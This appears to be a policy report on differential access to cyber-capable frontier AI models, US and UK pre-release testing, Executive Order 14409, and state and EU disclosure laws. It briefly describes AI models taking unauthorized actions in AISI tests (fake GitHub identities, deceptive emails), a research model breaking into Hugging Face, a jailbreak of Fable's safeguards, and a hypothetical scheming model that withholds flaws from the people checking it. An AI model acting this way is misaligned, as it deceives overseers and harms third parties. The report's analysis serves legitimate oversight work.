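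Anthropic also gave more reassuring reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. It said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it probably leaves out the slowest cases.

By November, those early reports were more than five months old. The 75 patches in May covered only serious flaws, so the right baseline for later totals is the count for all severities, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard:

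| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, so more time did help, but the number without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. Some of the reports are mistaken and many of the flaws are minor, so the real problem is smaller than the backlog. But a flaw counts as patched once a maintainer releases a fix, and many users may not have installed it.

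Checking also remains slow. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November, the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent out only 1,862 reports that the firms had reviewed. Some of the other findings were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report the rest.

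### The dispute over the results

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, judges the project much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Garrity took the lower number from Anthropic's public ledger, which may lag behind the dashboard because it lists findings individually and hides most details until a disclosure period ends. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. That may partly reflect slow record-keeping, since Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that the ledger was not updated between May and about the start of September.

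Duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670 over the same two months. This is weak evidence that outsiders are rediscovering the flaws, though Garrity took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing them while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The ledger counts already known flaws as "withdrawn", along with other retractions, and that category had only 419 entries. Rediscovery is still a real danger, and VulnCheck had warned in June that attackers might find some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

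The two sides also disagree about the quality of the reports. Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainer doesn't think worth fixing. The figure therefore shows that the model rarely invents a flaw, but not that each report is useful. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a much worse experience for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl. He received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still needed assessment.

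Curl's results may not be typical, because it is a single project and an unusually well-examined one. VulnCheck links curl's results to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends findings without human review to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as suited to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers get findings faster but have to check them themselves. Anthropic had sent unchecked reports before the launch; they made up 1,129 of the 1,596 reports it had sent by May.

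Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of them. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or maintainers may have patched them in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The figures fit both explanations, and attackers may also have used some flaws without anyone noticing.

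Open-source software is also the hardest case for a program like this, and Glasswing's partners seem to have found far more flaws in their own code. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. In May, Anthropic had announced more than 10,000 serious ones. More than 33,000 of the flaws that partners and Anthropic found have so far been rated high or critical. The numbers come from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. The number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of safety than the number found.

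In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, compared with about 3 a day for the open-source flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers or a disclosure process. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but having engineers and control over the code seems to have mattered more to the pace of repair than having the unreleased model.

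In October, when it introduced a program for critical infrastructure, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The program sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had also announced $35 million in credits for more open-source repair. The credits buy AI work, which helps with writing and testing patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

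### Withholding a model or filtering it

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.5. According to ORF Middle East, the company rated the model's hacking ability as "High" under its own safety framework and put stricter automated safeguards on it. It also expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that vets defenders who want more advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version.

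OpenAI therefore mainly restricted what people could do with its model, while Anthropic at first limited who could use Mythos. OpenAI's method gives every customer some benefit immediately, but its safety depends on how well the filters and identity checks work. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. If that was true, Anthropic's method was safer, but it left most defenders with an older model for longer.

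The two approaches have since converged. Anthropic released Fable with filters in June, and in October it merged Glasswing with its own program for vetted security professionals. The result has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software |
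| Red Team | Organizations only | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why users are sorted this way. The skills used to find and fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it, so the filters on public models block most security work, including legitimate work.

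The think tank IAPS had proposed something similar before Mythos existed. Its *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends "differential access", which means shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It describes three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** is for capabilities that carry little risk. The developer makes them widely available and encourages defenders to use them.
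- **Manage Access** is for riskier ones. How much a user can do depends on who they are and what they need.
- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous. Almost nobody gets access, but the developer still finds a way to give it to selected defenders.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a differential access program. Even in the strictest case, defenders get access first because they need time to prepare before adversaries get the same capability. Glasswing was close to Deny by Default in April, and the October tiers look more like Manage Access.

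Differential access can give defenders the benefits of a model without giving them the model itself. Since August, Anthropic has been working with security companies that run Mythos 5 inside their own products. A customer might receive a patch or a warning but could not ask the model for an exploit. A hospital with no security researchers could benefit through a supplier it already uses. But the patches and warnings contain some information about weaknesses, so the seller has to check that customers own the systems they are scanning.

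### Who gets left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes the original group as an elite and limited commercial consortium. Its members were mostly companies that already had some of the world's best security teams.

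Anthropic's selection rule partly justifies this choice. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a small dental practice that installs updates gets the same repair as a bank. Starting with shared software therefore protects more people than giving the model to the same number of dental practices. But repairing shared software doesn't fix a hospital's badly configured network or the program a contractor wrote for it ten years ago. Whether 200 well-chosen partners are enough depends on how much of the danger comes from shared software and how much from local systems, which we can't determine from counts of flaws in open-source code.

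Foreign governments had a similar complaint. ORF Middle East noted that, as of May, Anthropic had not publicly named any company from outside the United States as a partner. Germany's central bank called for European access to Mythos. The European Central Bank brought together risk officers from eurozone banks, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and cybersecurity agency. A minister in Singapore told parliament that the government had no direct access and shouldn't assume it would always get such models early. Switzerland's financial regulator warned instead that broad, uncontrolled availability would be a risk to the financial system.

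These positions are compatible, since a regulator can want its own banks to have a model without wanting everyone to have it. But no foreign regulator could force an American company to provide access. Anthropic couldn't decide freely either, because the White House blocked its proposal to expand access from about 50 organizations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power.

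The June expansion addressed part of the complaint. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Small defenders have also had more options since October. On its support pages, Anthropic invites independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards to apply for the Defense tier. Early access has therefore become less exclusive, but this happened about six months after the first partners got it.

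Anthropic still decides which defenders get early access, with growing involvement from the US government. Its launch partners included Amazon and Google, both investors in the company, but not OpenAI, its closest rival. This probably did little harm because OpenAI had its own model within weeks, but exclusion might do more harm to a weaker competitor or a country in a dispute with Washington. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body spanning the public and private sectors might be best placed to run this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could apply a published rule and hear appeals. Until one exists, an organization that Anthropic turns down can only apply to another company.

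Developers are also the first to use new models to secure their own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company reached this total by late November. An internal "issue" may be much less serious than a confirmed vulnerability, so the number isn't comparable with the 629 open-source patches. Better security at Anthropic also helps others by making its models harder to steal. But the fixes are another sign that the organizations best placed to use a new model are the ones that need the least help.

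### When a repair helps the attacker

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched version of a program with the old one, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take an expert days or weeks, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of developing an exploit. WannaCry hit many organizations that hadn't installed a patch released two months earlier. Glasswing could therefore make a hospital less safe for a while if it updates slowly, because patching a previously unknown flaw lets any competent attacker study it.

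The best answer is that attackers would soon have found many of these flaws anyway. If they get a comparable model in six months, patching a flaw now gives the hospital six months to update, whereas without a patch it would have no defense. This argument is less convincing for obscure flaws that only the strongest model can find. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so attackers don't get a ready-made explanation right away, but they can still see the patch. The company also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

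Deciding how long to keep an unpatched flaw secret is just as difficult. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws from January 2027, instead of the usual 90. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws quickly, but if a volunteer maintainer has dozens of reports waiting, the details could be published before there is a fix.

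### Defending with a model the developer has surpassed

Early access doesn't guarantee that defenders have the developer's best model. In November, Anthropic was using an internal research version of Claude, which customers didn't have, for its mathematical proofs. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 after Mythos Preview, and the October tiers include new models as they come out. Partners are closer to the internal frontier than the public is, but may still be weeks or months behind it.

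This hardly matters against criminals, who don't have the internal model either. A somewhat older model with full access to the source code may be enough to find a flaw before they do.

Partners' dependence on the developer matters much more if the danger comes from the developer's leaders or from the model itself. The developer chooses which version partners get, runs it on computers it controls and can withdraw it. Demski's worry about defenders who get their tools from the attacker applies here too. A scheming model could report thousands of real flaws while withholding a few to exploit later. Partners can verify the flaws it reports but have no simple way to notice omissions. Searching the same code with another company's model would help, provided that model is about as good and doesn't also withhold flaws. Early access from one company therefore restores some of the balance between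 defenders and criminals, but the balance between that company and everyone else still depends on its rivals.

### Biology and persuasion

Anthropic expects the same problem to arise with other capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, but the features that make early access useful in software are partly missing elsewhere. A software company can change its own code, test the change automatically and send copies to a billion users at almost no cost. If a model discovered a way for a virus to escape the immune system, a vaccine against it would need clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it. The gap between finding a weakness and repairing it is already months long in open-source software, and in biology it could be years.

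Some biological defenses are software, though, and early access can help them in much the same way. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past these programs. Before publishing, they had worked confidentially with screening providers on a patch, which caught most but not all of the dangerous designs. Early access could also help vaccine researchers start sooner, but for threats nobody can predict, money for air filters and protective masks would probably help more than a better model.

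Persuasion is even harder to defend against, because there is no code to repair and no agreed test of whether someone has become more resistant. Defenders can instead put checks on the decisions a deceived person might make. At one of Glasswing's partner banks, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank could intervene because the money had to pass through its systems. Voters who believe a false story don't have to pass a similar check before acting on it, and giving election officials a better model a few weeks early wouldn't create one.

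## Government access to models before release

A government's legal powers could make it the strongest counterweight to a company with a powerful unreleased model, as long as officials know what the model can do. In the United States and Britain, officials mostly find out because companies choose to show them.

### The American and British testers

The US government's main AI testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let it test their models in 2024 and have since renegotiated the terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National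 Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. At least one part of the US government has therefore had access to models beyond the public frontier. NIST didn't say how many of the models were unreleased, or how long their developers' staff had already been using them.

Developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, because safeguards that block a model from writing an exploit would keep testers from learning whether it could write one. These versions also resemble what a developer's own staff may use, as the intrusion into Hugging Face showed. The center can test models in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies take part.

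The center has no power to demand a model or block its release. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and that a company that found a dangerous capability could legally release the model without submitting it. The center's main leverage is that Congress might pass a stricter law if companies stopped cooperating.

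The center is also small and unstable. In spring 2026, the White House pushed out the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and the next director resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a tenth of the usage credits Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners. The center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials said its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the center more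 money and influence.

Britain's AISI has more money and, in Brundage's view, more overall capacity. Its weakness is that it depends on foreign companies and, increasingly, on a foreign government:

| Model | AISI's access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published its evaluation in April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards before the launch on June 9 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before the launch on September 1 |
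| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before the release on September 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House asked the companies to wait for an American review |

The Financial Times reported the Mythos 5.1 decision, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave comparable American organizations access and hasn't explained why it left AISI out. The White House made its request three weeks later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report in which a senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model." That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless the policy is only that Americans review models first. Even then, a long American review could leave the British no time for testing before the launch.

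AISI's tests add to the American ones. In July, it gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and switched off key safeguards against hacking. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Testing a model without safeguards is therefore risky in itself. But AISI told the public what had happened, and its American counterpart no longer publishes its results, so the public could lose this kind of information if AISI is shut out.

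### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It asks for government access to models up to 30 days before release, and Section 3 sets out how the government is supposed to get that access. An earlier draft reportedly asked for access 90 days before release (IT Pro, *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*).

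Under section 3(a), officials create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this makes the director responsible for both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

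The threshold covers only hacking. A model that tripled the pace of AI research but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below it, even though it might do more to put its owner ahead. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Theo Bearman recommends also considering a model's abilities in automated AI research and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

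Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." It can also work with the government to choose those partners, though the order sets no criteria for choosing them. Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that wasn't chosen couldn't use it to sue.

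Section 3(c) says nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, since it doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, though Sam Altman told employees this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The company released the model more widely in July.

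A company that saw this happen would have good reason to volunteer. In late June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models, which Meta had not yet agreed to do. In early August, Meta was among the companies that accepted the new framework at a White House meeting.

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its main terms, based on accounts from people familiar with the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and the company's employees have limited access. Officials encouraged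 companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision to keep the framework private was "baffling." The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The White House request about British testers suggests that in practice it can prevent sharing, at least until American officials have finished testing.

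### A review that depends on plans for release

The 30 days count backward from the date a developer plans to share its model with partners. This can work well if the developer plans to share it quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners less than six weeks after giving it to most of its staff. A full 30-day review before that would have given the government the model within 12 days of most employees getting it.

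But if a developer doesn't plan to release a model, there is no release date to count from. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under section 3(b), the company could have asked the government whether that model was covered, but nothing in the order would have prompted it to ask. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wants the NSA to explicitly consider internal models, whether or not their developers plan to release them. The center's earlier tests of unreleased models show that such a review is possible, though some of those models may already have been planned for release.

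Asking for nearly finished models makes sense if the main fear is misuse by customers, because customers will get the finished version and its filters, but it makes less sense if the fear is misuse by the developer. Suppose staff use a model for three months and officials see it only in the third. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by almost half in the two months before the review starts, and staff may already have a successor.

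The limit on employees' access is unusual because it applies to internal use, which Nolan notes was missing from many earlier governance proposals. If officials enforced it strictly, they might briefly have access to a better model than most of the company's staff. But the limit seems to apply only to models a company submits. Losing the use of its best model for a month would set back a company whose research depends on it, so the limit, which is meant to secure models before release, could lead companies to keep them internal instead.

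The NSA is reportedly considering a rule that would avoid this problem in one field, code-breaking. A company would have to report a code-breaking discovery even if it never released the model that made it.

### Testing a model and using it

Officials who can only test a model learn what others may soon be able to do to them, but they still have to defend themselves with older AI. Under section 3(b), a company's conditions for access can include limits on how the government uses the model, but the order doesn't specify those limits. Bearman thinks the government should use the model for defense during the 30 days while evaluators continue their tests. This seems sensible, since a flaw the model finds in a federal network on the first day is worth repairing immediately. But defensive work would compete with the evaluation for time and experts, and Bearman notes that outside evaluators have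 already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

Other parts of the order deal with defense after the review. Section 2(c) tells officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate." Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS warns that a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team won't become safer just by getting access to a powerful model. Funding could also be a problem for the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested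 money for it.

The government can also use a model to attack. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals." Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The NSA helps decide which models the government reviews, and it also stands to gain from any flaws those models find. It had much the same conflict of interest with EternalBlue.

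### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government widening the gap for other people began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both products use the same model, but Fable, the public one, has stronger safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department orders it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
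| June 26 | The government lets a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut everybody out. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

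Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also says CAISI researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. It ended the dispute by training a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

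Officials had a reason to act quickly, because if a simple trick had given every Fable user the hacking ability of Mythos, even a few days of delay could have been harmful. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent legal process. But a rule based on nationality was badly suited to this danger, since it would have let American criminals keep access while excluding a Canadian hospital's security team.

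For 19 days, Anthropic's customers had to use older models or go to a competitor. The order didn't apply to Anthropic's American staff. American organizations were the first to regain access. The European Union had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't begin testing Mythos 5 until September, when Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5.1. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access.

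The suspension lasted only nineteen days and probably did most users little lasting harm. However, it only restricted the use of a finished model, and as Chatham House observes, controls just before release don't slow frontier development. If a government repeatedly delays releases while developers keep working, the public falls further behind the developers.

The dispute also led Anthropic to work more closely with the government. The company promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. These promises, too, apply to models intended for broad release.

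### When the state has the lead

A government that sees every new model first, helps choose who gets it next and can use it in its own operations could become the dominant party itself without nationalizing anything. American agencies already do some of each. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), published in July, describes how control over access was shifting from the companies to the administration. Chatham House reports that on June 5, Trump directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that wanted to refuse a dangerous request would have to give up its government business.

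Competition between companies gives little protection against a bloc of this kind. The bloc would also have exclusive access, which Davidson and colleagues consider one route to a coup. Each measure has an ordinary security purpose, and none of this means that American officials intend a coup. A government that knew nothing about internal models would also be a poor check on the companies.

The best reply is that an elected government is more accountable than a company. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Legislators can hold hearings, and courts can strike down unlawful orders, as a federal court in California did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Government access also means two organizations know about a dangerous model instead of one, and either could expose the other's misconduct.

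This reply is convincing about which powers exist, but people can use them only if they know what the government is doing. The threshold for review is classified and the framework is unpublished. The testing center has also stopped releasing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge, told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned." The end of the Fable suspension isn't strong evidence of accountability, because the government changed course after private talks with Anthropic, without a vote or court ruling.

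Elections also don't protect people in other countries, who can't vote in them but may depend on American models or be targets of their use. For them, and for Americans worried about their own government, AISI has the advantage that an American president can't dismiss its director or stop it from publishing. But the White House can ask American companies not to give AISI their models, as it did in September.

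## Laws and commitments on disclosing unreleased models

American officials see unreleased models mostly because companies choose to share them, and the White House can ask those companies not to show the models to anyone else. Disclosure would depend less on anyone's goodwill if the law required developers to report on their internal models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, and some of their rules apply to models that a developer uses but hasn't released.

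### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and has nearly the same rules on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares both laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, which contains detailed commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

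| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The same office, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
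| RAISE | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | A summary every three months |
| RAISE | A critical safety incident | The same department, or another authority in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| EU | Learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations | The European Commission | Two weeks |
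| EU | A serious incident at any stage of a model's life | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| EU | Putting a model on the market | The AI Office | A detailed report, normally by the time of release |

The state fines are small. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

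Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors can check what a company reports about itself, which California's emergency office has no means of doing. How much the audits reveal about unreleased models will depend on whether auditors examine a company's own use of AI or mainly the safeguards on its products.

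SB 53's summaries are the first regular reports on internal models that any American state has required, but they can arrive late. If staff start using a model the day after the company sends a summary, the state may not learn of it for three months, during which time horizons grow by nearly 80% at the current pace. For Mythos, a summary sent at the end of March 2026 would have reached California about a month after most of Anthropic's staff got an early version and only a week before the public announcement.

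Incident reports come faster, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

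SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem for anyone worried about the balance of power. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed serious crimes without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. A chief executive who used a secret model to plan a takeover of a market or a government would be supervising it closely, so the company's quarterly summary could leave out that use and still comply.

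### How internal models fall outside the rules

Kwon and Casper trace most of the gaps to product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale. SB 53 and RAISE both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report that a developer must issue with each new model isn't due while the model stays inside the company. Both laws separately require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

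European law may reach further. The AI Act's duties apply to general-purpose models that a company places on the market. A recital in the Act states that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. A developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased model with access to code and other tools could therefore have duties under the Act. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

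No court has tested this reading, and a developer that kept its model to its American offices could argue that the Act doesn't apply. Even if it does, the detailed report is required only for models put on the market. For an internal model, European officials would mainly get the company's general safety framework and news of any serious incidents. They might also get the two-week notice about large training runs. That would be the earliest warning under any of these laws, but officials would learn from it how big the model was and little about what it could do.

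Stix and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, when they examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include more than public or commercial release. California and New York, the two states that matter most, have since adopted the narrower definition, which makes the broader reading harder to support there.

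Periodic reports are also poorly suited to internal models, which can change often. A released model has to stay fairly stable because customers build on it, but a company can retrain its internal model on company code every day, connect it to new tools and make several variants for different jobs. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose, and each one may look minor. The EU's Code ties new assessments to changes in capability instead of fixed dates, but it also relies on the developer to notice those changes.

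Officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists, and this is the hardest gap to close. Customers, independent researchers and reporters turn up information about a released model even without the developer's cooperation, but an internal model has none of these observers. New York requires large developers to register every two years, so the state will at least have a list of companies, though not of their models. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on safety risks and report concerns, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law, RAISE, has no equivalent protection. This seems like a serious omission, because an employee may be the only person able to tell the state that a summary is false.

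Kwon and Casper suggest making duties depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or runs it with fewer safeguards. Regulators would find that hard to verify. A reporting threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could exclude a dangerous model that needs little computing or include a harmless one that needs a lot.

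### What developers could disclose

The state laws ask for summaries without specifying much of what goes in them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions in four categories. They also set out what answering would cost the company and how it could limit those costs:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main cost | How to limit it |
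|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and what share of internal computing they use | Reveals research strategy and may provoke rivals | Publish rough figures, or give exact ones only to regulators and auditors |
| Usage | The tasks models do, and how long they work without human direction | Reveals working methods and invites criticism | Describe uses broadly in public and in detail to trusted outsiders |
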